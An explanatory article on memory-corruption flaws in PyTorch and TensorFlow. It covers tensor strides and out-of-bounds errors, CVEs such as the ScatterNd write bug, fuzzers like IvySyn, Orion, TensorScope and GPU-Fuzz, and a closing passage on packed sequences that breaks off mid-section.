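# Memory-corruption vulnerabilities in deep-learning frameworks: model loading and tensor code

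## Tensors, native code and memory errors

A deep-learning framework is a software library for building, training and running neural networks. PyTorch and TensorFlow are two of the most widely used. People call them from Python, but most of the arithmetic runs in native code, which here means C, C++ or CUDA compiled to machine instructions. CUDA is NVIDIA's extension of C++ for programming graphics processors (GPUs). Python checks every access to a list and raises an error when the index is out of range, but C++ generally does no such check. If native code computes a wrong position in memory, the processor will usually read or write there anyway.

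Memory corruption occurs when a program writes to memory it should not write to, or treats memory as something it is not. It becomes a security vulnerability when an attacker can trigger it, for instance with a malformed input or model file. In deep-learning frameworks, it tends to start with a number that describes data incorrectly, such as a shape, an index, or a length in a file header.

This can happen in a great deal of native code. Debian's source listing for PyTorch 2.6.0, the version in the Linux distribution's current stable release, counts 900,333 lines of C++ and 1,278,832 of Python. For version 2.9.1, Debian counts 942,030 lines of C++, and its *pytorch* tracker page shows 2.12.1 in testing. Line counts are a crude measure of risk, since many of those lines never use a raw memory address.

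### From a Python call to a kernel

A tensor is a multi-dimensional array of numbers. An operator is a function on tensors that users call, such as addition, and a kernel is its native implementation for one kind of device. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on finding framework bugs automatically, describes three layers. Kernels are at the bottom, bindings in the middle translate Python arguments into C++ ones, and the documented Python functions at the top may check their arguments or may be plain wrappers. Python code can call the bindings directly, even those not meant for users, so a check only in the top layer does not protect the kernel.

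When a program calls `torch.add(a, b)`, generated C++ code unpacks the Python arguments into C++ objects and then calls the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that selects which code to run. *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher* (ezyang, 2020) explains that the dispatcher holds a table of function pointers for each operator. Some entries correspond to devices (CPU, CUDA) and others to features that cut across devices. The dispatcher computes a key from all the tensor arguments and some per-thread settings, then jumps to the entry with the highest priority.

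That entry is usually autograd, which records operations so that the framework can later compute gradients. After recording the operation, autograd excludes itself from the next lookup and calls the dispatcher again, which selects the CPU or CUDA kernel depending on where the tensors are. The kernel should then check its arguments, allocate memory for the result, switch to code for the right element type and do the computation.

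One Python call can run several operators. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025), a documentation page for hardware developers, shows the trace of a call to `randn` for a 3 by 3 tensor of random numbers. `randn` calls `empty`, which reserves memory without filling it, and then `normal_`, which writes the random values. The same page gives the number of built-in operators as over 3,500, including variants, and many of these have separate CPU and CUDA kernels.

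Developers write kernels in C and C++ rather than a safer language mainly for speed, but also for access to hardware. As Christou and colleagues note, C and C++ let developers maintain a tuned version of each operator for each device. GPU kernels require even more manual work. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes developers placing data by hand in the GPU's different memories and computing addresses with intricate pointer arithmetic, often bypassing safer abstractions. Some kernels also use the GPU's matrix units directly or contain fragments of its assembly language.

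CUDA tensor code is hard to verify. *KernelArmor* (2026) tested an automated system for proving CUDA code safe on 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels. The system fully established memory and thread safety for 84 implementations, reported potential problems in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. The potential problems are not confirmed bugs, and 648 of the 740 implementations came from a benchmark of machine-generated kernels, so the results are stronger evidence that verification is difficult than that PyTorch's own code is unsafe.

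Speed also affects where developers put checks. A check inside a loop that runs a billion times slows the program, so developers prefer to check once, before the loop. PyTorch's TensorAccessor, a helper class for reading single elements, checks the tensor's element type and number of dimensions when a kernel creates an accessor. After that, "every access is unchecked" (ezyang, 2019, *PyTorch internals*).

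A small addition kernel in PyTorch's since-deprecated tutorial *Registering a Dispatched Operator in C++* (2020) has the same structure. Its first line requires the two inputs to have equal sizes. The kernel then takes the raw address of each input and loops over the elements of the result, which has the size of the first input. Without the size check, nothing in the function would stop the loop from reading past the end of a shorter second input.

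When code spans several layers, the developers of each layer can easily assume that another layer does the checking. For example, a Python function may document a rule about valid shapes while the author of a fast kernel assumes the rule is already enforced. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as the central bug pattern in frameworks, in which each piece of code looks plausible alone but a check is missing at the boundary between them.

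### How a tensor maps onto memory

The numbers in a tensor are in its storage, a block of memory that PyTorch defines as an untyped array of bytes. Everything else about the tensor is a description of how to read that block:

- the shape, which gives the number of elements along each dimension;
- the element type, which fixes how many bytes each element takes (float32, a 32-bit floating-point number, takes 4);
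- the strides, one per dimension, which give the number of elements to move along the storage when that dimension's index rises by one;
- the offset, which gives the position in the storage of the tensor's first element.

To find an element, multiply each index by its stride, add the products to the offset, and convert from elements to bytes:

address = start of storage + element size × (offset + index₀ × stride₀ + index₁ × stride₁ + …)

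A 3 by 4 tensor of float32 values, laid out row by row from the start of its storage, has 12 elements of 4 bytes each, so the storage is 48 bytes long, numbered 0 to 47. Moving down one row advances four elements and moving right one column advances one, so the strides are 4 and 1. The last element, (2,3), is at position 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 and occupies bytes 44 to 47. Row index 3 does not exist, but the same formula puts element (3,0) at position 3 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 12, which begins at byte 48, the first byte outside the storage.

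Column index 5 does not exist either. Element (0,5) would be at position 5, byte 20, which is inside the storage and holds element (1,1). A kernel that used this index would read the wrong number but stay within the tensor's memory. An index can therefore be invalid for the tensor's shape without causing an out-of-bounds access, which here means a read or write beyond the memory allocated for an object.

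Strides exist because they let many operations run in almost no time. To transpose the example, PyTorch leaves all 48 bytes in place and creates a second description of the same storage, called a view, with shape 4 by 3 and strides 1 and 4. PyTorch's *Tensor Attributes* shows the same stride swap on a 2 by 5 tensor. A view of only the example's second row would have an offset of 4, because a tensor's first coefficient is the one at the storage offset, according to a lecture slide in Fleuret's *Tensor internals*.

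The price of this flexibility is that the description and the storage are separate things, and they can disagree. For a tensor that is not empty and has no negative strides, the furthest position it can reach is

offset + (size₀ − 1) × stride₀ + (size₁ − 1) × stride₁ + …

and this must be smaller than the number of elements the storage can hold. In the example it is 11, against 12. Whenever code builds a tensor from a shape, strides and an offset that came from elsewhere, something has to verify that inequality. Not every internal function does: PyTorch lists one, `_reshape_alias`, that creates a shared view "without safety checks", presumably because its callers have already made them.

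### Classes of memory error

Six kinds of error recur in this field. The examples use the 3 by 4 tensor where they can.

| Error | Definition | Tensor example |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | The program reads before the beginning or past the end of the memory allocated for an object | A kernel receives row index 3 and returns the four bytes that begin at byte 48 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes there instead | A kernel receives row index −1, does not convert it, and stores a value 16 bytes before the storage |
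| Use-after-free | The program uses memory after releasing it | A kernel keeps the storage's address, a resize moves the tensor to a new block, and the kernel writes to the old one |
| Integer overflow | A calculation gives a result too large for its integer type, which wraps round to a wrong value | A 65,536 by 65,536 tensor has 2³² elements; an unsigned 32-bit count of them comes to 0 |
| Type confusion | The program treats memory that holds one type of object as another type | A kernel reads the float32 storage as 12 eight-byte numbers, 96 bytes in all, when only 48 exist |
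| Use of uninitialised memory | The program reads memory before writing anything to it | `empty` reserves 12 elements, a kernel fills 11, and the caller receives whatever the last four bytes held before |

These errors often occur in chains. An integer overflow corrupts memory only indirectly, when the program allocates a block of the wrapped size and then writes the true number of elements into it. MITRE's *CWE-787*, the entry for out-of-bounds writes in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a case from a font-rendering library in which a bad conversion between integer types led to a wraparound, then a buffer that was too small, and finally the out-of-bounds write. Wider integers would prevent many such overflows, but ezyang warned that 64-bit indexing is much slower than 32-bit indexing in CUDA.

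Use-after-free bugs can arise because tensor views share storage. The framework must count the tensors that refer to each block of memory and free the block only when none remain. PyTorch's older C-style kernels managed these counts by hand, so a mistake could free a block too early.

Type confusion can be more serious than the example in the table. According to ezyang, PyTorch's interpreter passes values in a uniform two-word structure. One word holds the payload, which is often an address but sometimes a plain number, and the other holds a tag giving the payload's type. Code that assumed the payload was an address without checking the tag could treat an integer as a memory location.

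### What an error can lead to

The process can usually read byte 48 in the example, because operating systems hand out memory in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the processor checks permissions for each page, not each object. A read just past the tensor will therefore often succeed and return part of something else, and the program continues with a wrong number. If that number reaches an attacker, the program has leaked information. MITRE's *CWE-125*, on out-of-bounds reads, mentions cryptographic keys, personal data and memory addresses, which can make a separate flaw easier to exploit. If the access falls on a page that the process may not use, the operating system stops the process, which is enough to cause a denial of service when the service has many users.

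An out-of-bounds write is worse than an out-of-bounds read because it changes memory. It may corrupt a neighbouring tensor and cause a wrong result much later. It may also alter data that controls the program's execution, such as the return address, which tells the processor where to continue after a function ends. In some cases an attacker can use this to run code of their choosing. The outcome of a use-after-free depends on what has since been stored in the released block. MITRE's *CWE-416* lists corrupted data, crashes, leaks and, under particular conditions, code execution.

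A crash does not by itself show that code execution is possible. Christou and colleagues' tool records three kinds of abnormal termination, and only one, the segmentation fault, directly indicates a forbidden memory access. The others are deliberate aborts and arithmetic faults such as integer division by zero, which can occur when every memory access is in bounds. Even with an out-of-bounds write, an attacker needs some influence over where the write falls and what it contains, and the write must be able to reach data that controls the program's execution.

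Systems defend against memory corruption by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses, blocking the execution of memory that holds data, and inserting marker values that reveal an overflow. According to MITRE, none of these is a complete solution, and the program typically exits when one of them catches an attack, so a crash may mean that a defence worked. GPUs offer less of this protection. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GPUs do not separate writable memory from executable memory, so an out-of-bounds write there could change a kernel's own instructions.

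Memory errors can also occur without a crash. Li and colleagues tested PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle and found 13 new bugs. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those produced no error that a Python user would see. The researchers detected these five only because they ran every test under an NVIDIA tool that monitors GPU memory accesses.

### Attacks that are not memory corruption

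Several other attacks on machine-learning systems can look like memory corruption from the outside but require different fixes. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Poisoned weights result from tampering with the training data or the saved model so that the model behaves badly in circumstances the attacker chose. In both cases the kernels do the correct arithmetic on the correct memory, so adding a bounds check would not prevent the attack.

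Model files that run code by design are easily confused with memory corruption, since both can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Some checkpoints, which store a model's weights, use pickle, a Python format that can call functions during loading. An attacker who can get such a file loaded without restrictions doesn't need a memory error. Memory errors matter most where the user had reason to expect safety, such as in a loader that should accept only data or an operator that should reject a bad shape.

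### CVE, CNA and CVSS

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one reported vulnerability in a particular product. An authorised body called a CNA (CVE Numbering Authority) assigns the number, and a software vendor can be the CNA for its own products. The CWE numbers in MITRE's catalogue identify types of weakness, so thousands of CVEs can share the label CWE-787.

Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVEs for memory-safety issues in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022. Their tool helped developers find and fix 61 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, which led to 39 CVEs. As these figures suggest, the number of CVEs depends on how people report and group flaws as well as on how many flaws there are. Maintainers and researchers also do not always agree on which crashes deserve a CVE.

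CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A formula computes the base score from several properties of the flaw: whether an attack works over a network or only from the same machine, what privileges it needs, whether a user must do something first, and how far it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first property is hard to set for a framework, because it depends on how the framework is used. The same faulty kernel may be out of an outsider's reach in a researcher's notebook but reachable by anyone on the internet when it runs behind a web service, and the base score allows only one value for both cases.

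## Missing checks in tensor operators and how fuzzers find them

A kernel computes memory addresses from its arguments, so code must first check that the arguments describe the memory correctly. In many operators, this check is missing or incomplete. Researchers look for these gaps by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

### How a valid-looking argument becomes a bad address

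Python code can call an operator with arguments that have the right types but are wrong for the tensors involved, such as a row index of 7 for a tensor with three rows.

A kernel has to check an index supplied by the caller against both ends of the valid range. TensorFlow's EditDistance operator counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, and it uses the caller's indices to compute where to write each result. Christou and colleagues found that the kernel rejected positions past the end of the output but not negative ones, so a negative position caused a write before the start of the output. The developers fixed this by adding a single comparison.

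Some operators need their input tensors to be consistent with one another. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of TensorFlow's SparseTensorDenseAdd, which adds a sparse tensor to an ordinary one. The sparse tensor consists of a list of positions and a list of values, which must be the same length. Each list can be valid on its own, but a kernel that loops over the positions without comparing the lengths will read past the end of a shorter list of values. Sequence utilities have the same problem when a length argument doesn't match the data.

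Empty tensors are legal but easy to forget. A tensor of shape 0 by 4 has no elements and may have no storage, so a kernel that reads the first element before its loop can dereference a null pointer. If the kernel divides by the size of the first dimension, the processor raises an arithmetic fault instead.

Negative and very large sizes can both cause bugs. C++ code that converts a negative size to an unsigned type gets a huge positive number, and code that copies a large 64-bit size into a 32-bit variable keeps only the lower 32 bits. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, CVE-2019-16778, to a conversion from 64 to 32 bits.

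A wrong element type can also crash a kernel. When Christou and colleagues compared their fuzzer, IvySyn, with Google's Python fuzzer Atheris, they found four TensorFlow crashes that only Atheris triggered, by passing arguments of the wrong type. IvySyn could not find them because it always supplied the correct types.

Finally, a check in Python does not cover calls that bypass it. PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim` is an internal function that normally receives its arguments from other PyTorch code. Its kernel copies the tensor's shape into a C++ list and inserts a new size at a position chosen by the caller. Christou and colleagues found that the kernel checked neither the size nor the position, so a direct call from Python could write an eight-byte value outside the list. This write corrupts memory while the kernel is still computing the shape and does not involve the tensor's storage.

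### ScatterNd: from an index to an out-of-bounds write

The ScatterNd operator takes a tensor of indices, a tensor of values and an output shape, and builds a tensor of that shape with the values placed at the indices. GitHub's advisory *TensorFlow vulnerable to OOB write in `scatter_nd` in TF Lite* (September 2022) describes a flaw, CVE-2022-35939, in an implementation that accepted indices below zero or beyond the output. The CVE record, MITRE's *Out of bounds write in `scatter_nd` op in TensorFlow Lite*, links to about 40 lines of a reference kernel in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices.

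Take again the 3 by 4 tensor of float32 values, whose storage is 48 bytes long, and suppose that a program uses ScatterNd to fill whole rows of it. For each row, the kernel has to do three things:

1. Read a row index from the index tensor.
2. Multiply it by 4, the number of elements in a row, to get a starting position.
3. Write four values to the output from that position onwards.

Row index 2 gives position 8, so the values go into bytes 32 to 47, which hold the last row. Row index 3 gives position 12, so all four values go into bytes 48 to 63, outside the storage. Row index −1 gives position −4, which is 16 bytes before the storage begins.

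If the program supplies separate row and column indices, a bad index such as (0,5) may still fall inside the storage, and the kernel would then overwrite element (1,1). This fits the two outcomes in GitHub's advisory, a write to the wrong index and a crash.

Shape checks would not have caught the problem, because it lay in the index values. A program often knows the shapes of its tensors before any kernel runs, but an earlier operator may compute the indices just before the kernel reads them. The kernel therefore has to check every index as it reads it, inside the loop, where developers are most reluctant to add computation.

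To protect memory, a fix must check that the starting position is not negative and that the last value falls within the output. Those checks would still let (0,5) through, because catching it requires comparing each index with the size of its own dimension. TensorFlow's developers included their fix in version 2.10.0 and said they would also add it to 2.9.1, 2.8.1 and 2.7.2. *CVE-2022-35939*, an entry from the Croatian response team CERT.hr, lists no known workaround.

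Someone who controls the index and value tensors can influence where the write falls and what it contains. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2022-35939* (2022), classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, but its severity scores differ widely. GitHub's score, listed in OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to OOB write in `scatter_nd` in TF Lite* (2022), is 7.0, based on a network attack that is difficult to carry out and does limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. CERT.hr shows 9.8, with component scores that correspond to an easy network attack and severe harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Both scores depend on an outsider being able to influence the indices over a network.

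### When the caller passes a raw address

CVE-2025-3136 concerns `caching_allocator_delete`, a PyTorch function whose only argument is the memory address to release. Python code uses it to release GPU memory reserved with `caching_allocator_alloc`. Both functions use PyTorch's caching allocator, which obtains large blocks of memory from CUDA and hands out parts of them, because asking CUDA for memory every time would be slow.

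An allocator can partly protect itself by checking its records and refusing to free any address it did not allocate. But those records don't show whether the program still needs the memory, so passing the address of memory that a live tensor is using still causes a use-after-free.

NVD's *CVE-2025-3136* says that `torch.cuda.memory.caching_allocator_delete` can cause memory corruption in PyTorch 2.6.0, that the attack must be local and that an exploit is public. OpenCVE's *PyTorch CUDACachingAllocator.cpp torch.cuda.memory.caching_allocator_delete memory corruption* (2025) lists low scores of 3.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 4.8 under CVSS 4.0. Both scores reflect only a small effect on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, which is odd for a flaw described as memory corruption. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-3136* states that the flaw affects none of the company's supported products.

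Low scores seem right here because anyone who can choose the number passed to this function can normally already run Python code in the same process, so they have little need to exploit a memory error. The flaw would matter more if a program passed the function a number supplied by an outsider, but programs have no obvious reason to do that.

### What past flaws had in common

Three studies have sorted large collections of past flaws by cause. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) has the oldest data, covering seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, up to September 2021. The researchers searched the libraries' histories for changes whose descriptions contained security-related words. They found 5,609, read them, and kept 683 as vulnerability fixes. Of these, 250 were in TensorFlow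 and 75 in PyTorch.

Of the 683 vulnerabilities, they classed 33% as memory, 28.9% as numeric and 14% as buffer vulnerabilities. Of the 226 memory cases, 133 were leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and some of the others were infinite loops. A leak can exhaust a machine's memory but doesn't corrupt it, so the 33% isn't the share that corrupt memory. Out-of-bounds accesses are mostly in the buffer group, which has 96 cases.

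The largest group of root causes, at 31.4%, involved data types. This group includes integer variables that are too small and failures to check the properties of a tensor or array, such as its shape. Those missing checks account for 42 of TensorFlow's 250 cases and 14 of PyTorch's 75. In one TensorFlow operator, −1 was a valid value for the argument `axis`, but the check also accepted every lower number, and the kernel then accessed memory before the start of a buffer. Developers fixed 22.6% of the 683 flaws by adding a check, and half of those checks concerned the properties of tensors or arrays.

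Lai and colleagues collected 3,049 vulnerabilities from TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, up to January 2023. They too searched for keywords and labelled the results by hand, with two authors working independently and agreeing closely (a kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement). They attributed 950 flaws, or 31%, to poor control of resources, a broad group that includes unchecked tensor shapes, out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free. They attributed 418 to wrong calculations, such as integer overflow and division by zero, and 112 to control flow, such as threads interfering with each other. The figure of 418 may be an error, because it also appears beside a different category in their table of weakness types.

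Shiri Harzevili and colleagues based their fuzzer, Orion, on the third collection. It has 376 records, 278 from TensorFlow's security advisories and 98 from PyTorch's public issue tracker. They used the issue tracker because PyTorch had only four published CVEs at the time. Their search terms for PyTorch included "slow" and "wrong result" as well as "buffer overflow", so some records may not concern memory. They found 33 root causes, and mismatches between arguments were among the main ones.

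Missing validation is prominent in all three studies, but their findings are not independent. TensorFlow supplies 71% of Lai and colleagues' sample and 74% of Orion's, and the periods overlap. The seven-library study also uses "vulnerability" loosely, since only 36 of its 683 cases had a CVE, all of them in TensorFlow. The percentages describe what developers had fixed or users had reported by some point between 2021 and 2023, depending on the study, and both frameworks have changed a great deal since.

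### How IvySyn fuzzes a kernel

Many fuzzers start from a valid file and change its bytes at random. This works well for an image decoder but badly for tensor operators, because random bytes rarely pass even the basic checks on argument types. Python functions don't usually declare what types they need, either. IvySyn gets round both problems by starting at the bottom, since a native function has to declare the type of each argument. It works as follows:

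1. **Find the kernels.** In TensorFlow, IvySyn collects the C++ classes that derive from a common kernel class. In PyTorch, it reads a file that lists the native functions and their argument types.
2. **Wrap them.** IvySyn renames each kernel and puts a wrapper in its place. The wrapper can call the original many times with different arguments.
3. **Run the framework's own tests.** When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the rest of the program is already in a suitable state for calling it, and the test supplies a set of valid arguments.
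4. **Change the arguments according to type.** For a tensor, the wrapper tries dimensions of random size (including zero), extreme values and up to 15 dimensions. For a single number, it tries zero and very large positive and negative values. It also tries swapping the original arguments around.
5. **Identify the inputs that caused a crash.** The wrapper writes down the number of each combination before trying it, so the last number in the log identifies the fatal one. A separate process then restarts the test.
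6. **Reproduce the crash from Python.** IvySyn converts the native arguments into Python values, looks up which Python binding leads to the kernel, writes a short program that calls it and runs the program.

A kernel that crashes in step 5 may be harmless in practice, because the code that calls it may reject the same inputs. The program from step 6 shows that the inputs can reach the kernel from Python. However, the program may call a low-level binding directly, and the documented function that wraps it may still reject them.

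Christou and colleagues fuzzed 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11 and found crashes in 184. IvySyn reproduced 135 of these from Python. Of the 32 PyTorch crashes it could not reproduce, 31 were in kernels without a Python binding. The work led to the 61 fixed vulnerabilities and 39 CVEs mentioned earlier.

Type information helped find crashes more than tracking code coverage did. Atheris, unlike IvySyn, measures which code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new code. On the same 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes and Atheris found 47. When the researchers gave Atheris IvySyn's type information, it found 64 but took about 85 hours, compared with nine for IvySyn. The comparison somewhat favours IvySyn because the researchers chose its test values after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and some PyTorch bug reports. They acknowledge that this may bias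 it towards bugs in those two frameworks.

Random dimension sizes triggered more crashes than any other change, 46 of the 135 reproduced. Tensors full of extreme values triggered another 25, all in TensorFlow.

### Other ways to choose the inputs

Orion makes fuller use of past flaws. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues turned their 33 root causes into 14 rules for changing a valid call. Five rules make arguments inconsistent with each other, for example by adding a dimension to one tensor and removing one from another. The other nine substitute edge-case values, such as a huge integer, a negative number or an empty list. Orion takes the valid calls from documentation, the frameworks' tests and public code. It also tests internal Python functions that other fuzzers mostly leave out.

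The researchers reported 135 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1, and the developers confirmed 76. Huge integers exposed 25 of the 76, and lists with huge elements exposed 15, so crude inputs could still crash both frameworks in 2023. The rules that model relations between arguments exposed only 8, although the researchers had stressed the need to model those relations.

In one comparison, on PyTorch 1.8.0, Orion found 34 bugs, while DeepRel, a fuzzer that tries one function's inputs on related functions, found 75. Orion's findings also overlapped little with those of two fuzzers that use large language models to write tests, so there are likely many bugs that none of these tools has found.

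A framework can also give a wrong answer without crashing, and a fuzzer then needs a reference to check the answer against. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) compares frameworks with each other, a technique called differential testing. Its tool, TensorScope, extracts rules about which functions are equivalent from programs that convert models from one framework to another. It then gives equivalent functions the same inputs and looks for crashes or different results.

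TensorScope also uses the comparison to choose its inputs. It extracts the limits on each argument from the documentation and from checks in the source code. Inputs that satisfy every framework's limits get past the early checks and reach deeper code. Where the limits differ, one framework may lack a check that another has. For example, if one accepts only positive sizes and another also accepts zero, zero is an obvious value to try. When a function rejects an input with an error message, TensorScope uses the message to refine the limits it extracted.

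Deng and colleagues tested 1,658 functions in six frameworks and found 257 bugs, 230 of them new. Of the 257 bugs, 177 were crashes, and about four-fifths of the crashes were segmentation faults. The other 80 were wrong or inconsistent results, mostly from differences in numerical precision.

GPU-Fuzz describes valid inputs with equations. For a convolution, which slides a small filter along the input, the output size along one dimension is

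output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter − 1) − 1) / stride + 1

The stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, and the dilation is the spacing between the input elements it covers. With an input size of 128, padding 1, dilation 1, filter size 5 and stride 1, the output size is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126. Li and colleagues give such equations to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints.

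By default, Z3 tends to return the simplest solution repeatedly. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz therefore picks one parameter at random, forbids its current value and requests another solution. It also forbids other values with the same hash (a short number computed from the value), which pushes Z3 further from earlier solutions. The resulting calls satisfy the equations but are often unusual, so they can pass the framework's argument checks and reach errors in the GPU code.

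This precision takes a lot of work. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 constraints for 13 operators from the documentation, and PyTorch alone has thousands of operators. In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz averaged 26 memory errors per run. NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole neural networks, recorded none, but it found nearly 300 numerical inconsistencies per run, which GPU-Fuzz doesn't check for. Only seven of GPU-Fuzz's 13 new bugs are invalid memory accesses, so the average of 26 presumably includes known bugs or repeated failures with the same cause.

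### Why GPU errors are often silent

Five of those seven invalid accesses, all in PyTorch 2.3.1, produced no error in Python. Four were writes to the GPU's main memory, and the fifth was a read from shared memory, a small, fast memory that a group of threads uses together. The causes included faulty boundary checks in pooling operators and a wrong index in a transposed convolution.

A GPU kernel that writes past the end of a tensor usually touches memory that belongs to the same process, so the write succeeds, the kernel finishes normally, and Python receives a result. PyTorch's caching allocator makes this more likely, because neighbouring tensors often come from the same large block.

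Even when the GPU detects a bad access, the error can be reported late. Python generally starts a GPU kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish, so the error may appear during a later, unrelated call. Li and colleagues found a TensorFlow bug that began as a silent out-of-bounds read and only later caused a crash.

The number of threads can be wrong too. CUDA runs a kernel as a grid of many threads, and each thread uses its position in the grid to work out which element to process. Li and colleagues describe a PyTorch transposed convolution in which C++ code counts the elements with a 64-bit integer and then stores the count in a 32-bit one. If the output is large enough, the count wraps around and PyTorch launches a grid of the wrong size. Li and colleagues say the grid is too small and its threads then write beyond the buffer. A small grid alone would only leave some elements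 unwritten, so another calculation must also have been inconsistent with the buffer's size.

NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which revealed the five silent bugs, also reports the thread and address responsible. For CPU code, developers can use AddressSanitizer, which adds checks at compile time. It doesn't cover GPU kernels, so Christou and colleagues could not use it to diagnose four PyTorch crashes.

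### From a crash to a security flaw

The four tools define failure differently, so their totals are not comparable.

| Tool | What it treats as a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn (Christou and colleagues) | The process ends with an abort, an arithmetic fault or a segmentation fault | 184 kernels |
| Orion (Shiri Harzevili and colleagues) | Python stops, an unexpected runtime error occurs, or CPU and GPU results differ | 135 reports |
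| TensorScope (Deng and colleagues) | The process crashes, or frameworks give different results | 257 bugs |
| GPU-Fuzz (Li and colleagues) | compute-sanitizer reports an error, or the kernel fails to run | 13 new bugs |

Christou and colleagues give the most detail about how serious their crashes were. Of the 135 that they reproduced from Python, 56 were deliberate aborts and 20 were arithmetic faults, neither of which corrupts memory. The remaining 59 were segmentation faults, and the researchers examined 55 of them with AddressSanitizer. In 28, the kernel had used a null address, which normally causes only a crash. They considered the other 27, a fifth of all the reproduced crashes, more dangerous. Of these, 22 were reads and 5 were out-of-bounds or otherwise misdirected writes.

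The CVEs don't follow this division. Of the 39 that came from IvySyn, 22 were for aborts. One was in TensorFlow's DeleteSessionTensor operator, where the kernel passed its input to a helper function without checking the shape. The helper did check it, and ended the whole process when the shape was wrong. The fix checks the shape earlier and raises an ordinary Python error. An abort like this is worth fixing in a server, where one bad request could interrupt everyone's work, but an attacker could not use it to change memory.

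The IvySyn researchers argue that control over the address in the 27 more dangerous crashes could let an attacker read or write memory at will. They didn't build attacks to demonstrate this, and they say that IvySyn doesn't automate that step.

It's even harder to tell whether an outsider could deliver the inputs. Christou and colleagues' main example of a possible victim is IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow. IBM's notices about TensorFlow flaws said an attacker could exploit them with a specially crafted request, but the researchers did not trace any of their own crashes through that service. Deng and colleagues are more cautious, noting that an application's users can't normally call operators directly, so an attacker would usually have to supply a crafted model. They describe the problem of determining whether a bug is reachable that way as intractable. The attack they demonstrated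 used inconsistent results between frameworks to lower the accuracy of three models by up to 3.5%, and it didn't involve memory corruption.

Whether an attacker can reach a bug depends partly on which argument triggers it. In a typical deployed model, the developer has fixed the strides, padding and axes, and a user supplies only the data and perhaps its length. An error that needs an absurd stride is therefore mainly a danger when someone loads a model from an untrusted source, and the same is probably true of many of the crashes that Orion found with huge integers. However, a model may compute its indices from the user's data, so an ordinary request could trigger an indexing flaw like the one in ScatterNd.

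## Packed and padded sequences: when lengths disagree with data

Sentences and recordings vary in length, but a tensor is rectangular, so a program that processes several sequences as a batch has to pad or pack them. PyTorch's `pad_sequence` extends every sequence to the length of the longest with a filler value, usually zero. Packing keeps only the real data and adds a short list of numbers that shows which rows belong to which step.

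An example in PyTorch's source code pads sequences of 25, 22 and 15 rows into a batch of 75 rows, 13 of which are filler. The amount of filler grows quickly as lengths differ more. One sequence of 10,000 rows and 99 sequences of 10 rows total 10,990 rows, but the padded batch has a million. Packing avoids computation on filler. It is used mainly for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state from each step to the next.

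### What a PackedSequence holds

PyTorch keeps a packed batch in an object called a PackedSequence, which has four fields:

- `data`, a single tensor with the rows of all the sequences;
- `batch_sizes`, the number of sequences that still have a row at each step;
- `sorted_indices`, the order in which packing arranged the sequences;
- `unsorted_indices`, the inverse of that order, for putting the sequences back.

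The sequences a = (1, 2, 3), b = (4, 5) and c = (6) have lengths 3, 2 and 1. Packing them stores the first element of each, then the second elements, then the third.

| Step | Sequences with a row | Rows of `data` | Values | Entry in `batch_sizes` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0 to 2 | 1, 4, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | a, b | 3 and 4 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | a | 5 | 3 | 1 |

There are six rows, and `batch_sizes` is [3,2,1]. The original lengths can be computed from `batch_sizes`, so they don't need a separate field. If the sequences are numbered from 0, the length of sequence s is the number of entries in `batch_sizes` greater than s, which again gives 3, 2 and 1.

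This layout requires the longest sequence to come first, so that the sequences still running at any step are the first few. If the lengths are 2, 1 and 3, PyTorch can sort them, and `sorted_indices` becomes [2,0,1]. To compute the inverse permutation, PyTorch allocates memory without initializing it, then writes one entry for each index. A valid permutation fills every entry, but if someone built the `PackedSequence` by hand and repeated an index, at least one entry would keep whatever the memory held before.

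### Nine rows where six exist

Suppose `data` still has six rows but `batch_sizes` is [3,3,3]. The list describes three full steps, or nine rows. A simple copy loop would take rows 0 to 2 for the first step and rows 3 to 5 for the second. The second step is already wrong, because row 5 belongs to sequence a and the loop gives it to sequence c. For the third step, the loop would read rows 6 to 8, which don't exist. If each row is one float32 value, the storage ends at byte 23 and the third step reads bytes 24 to 35.

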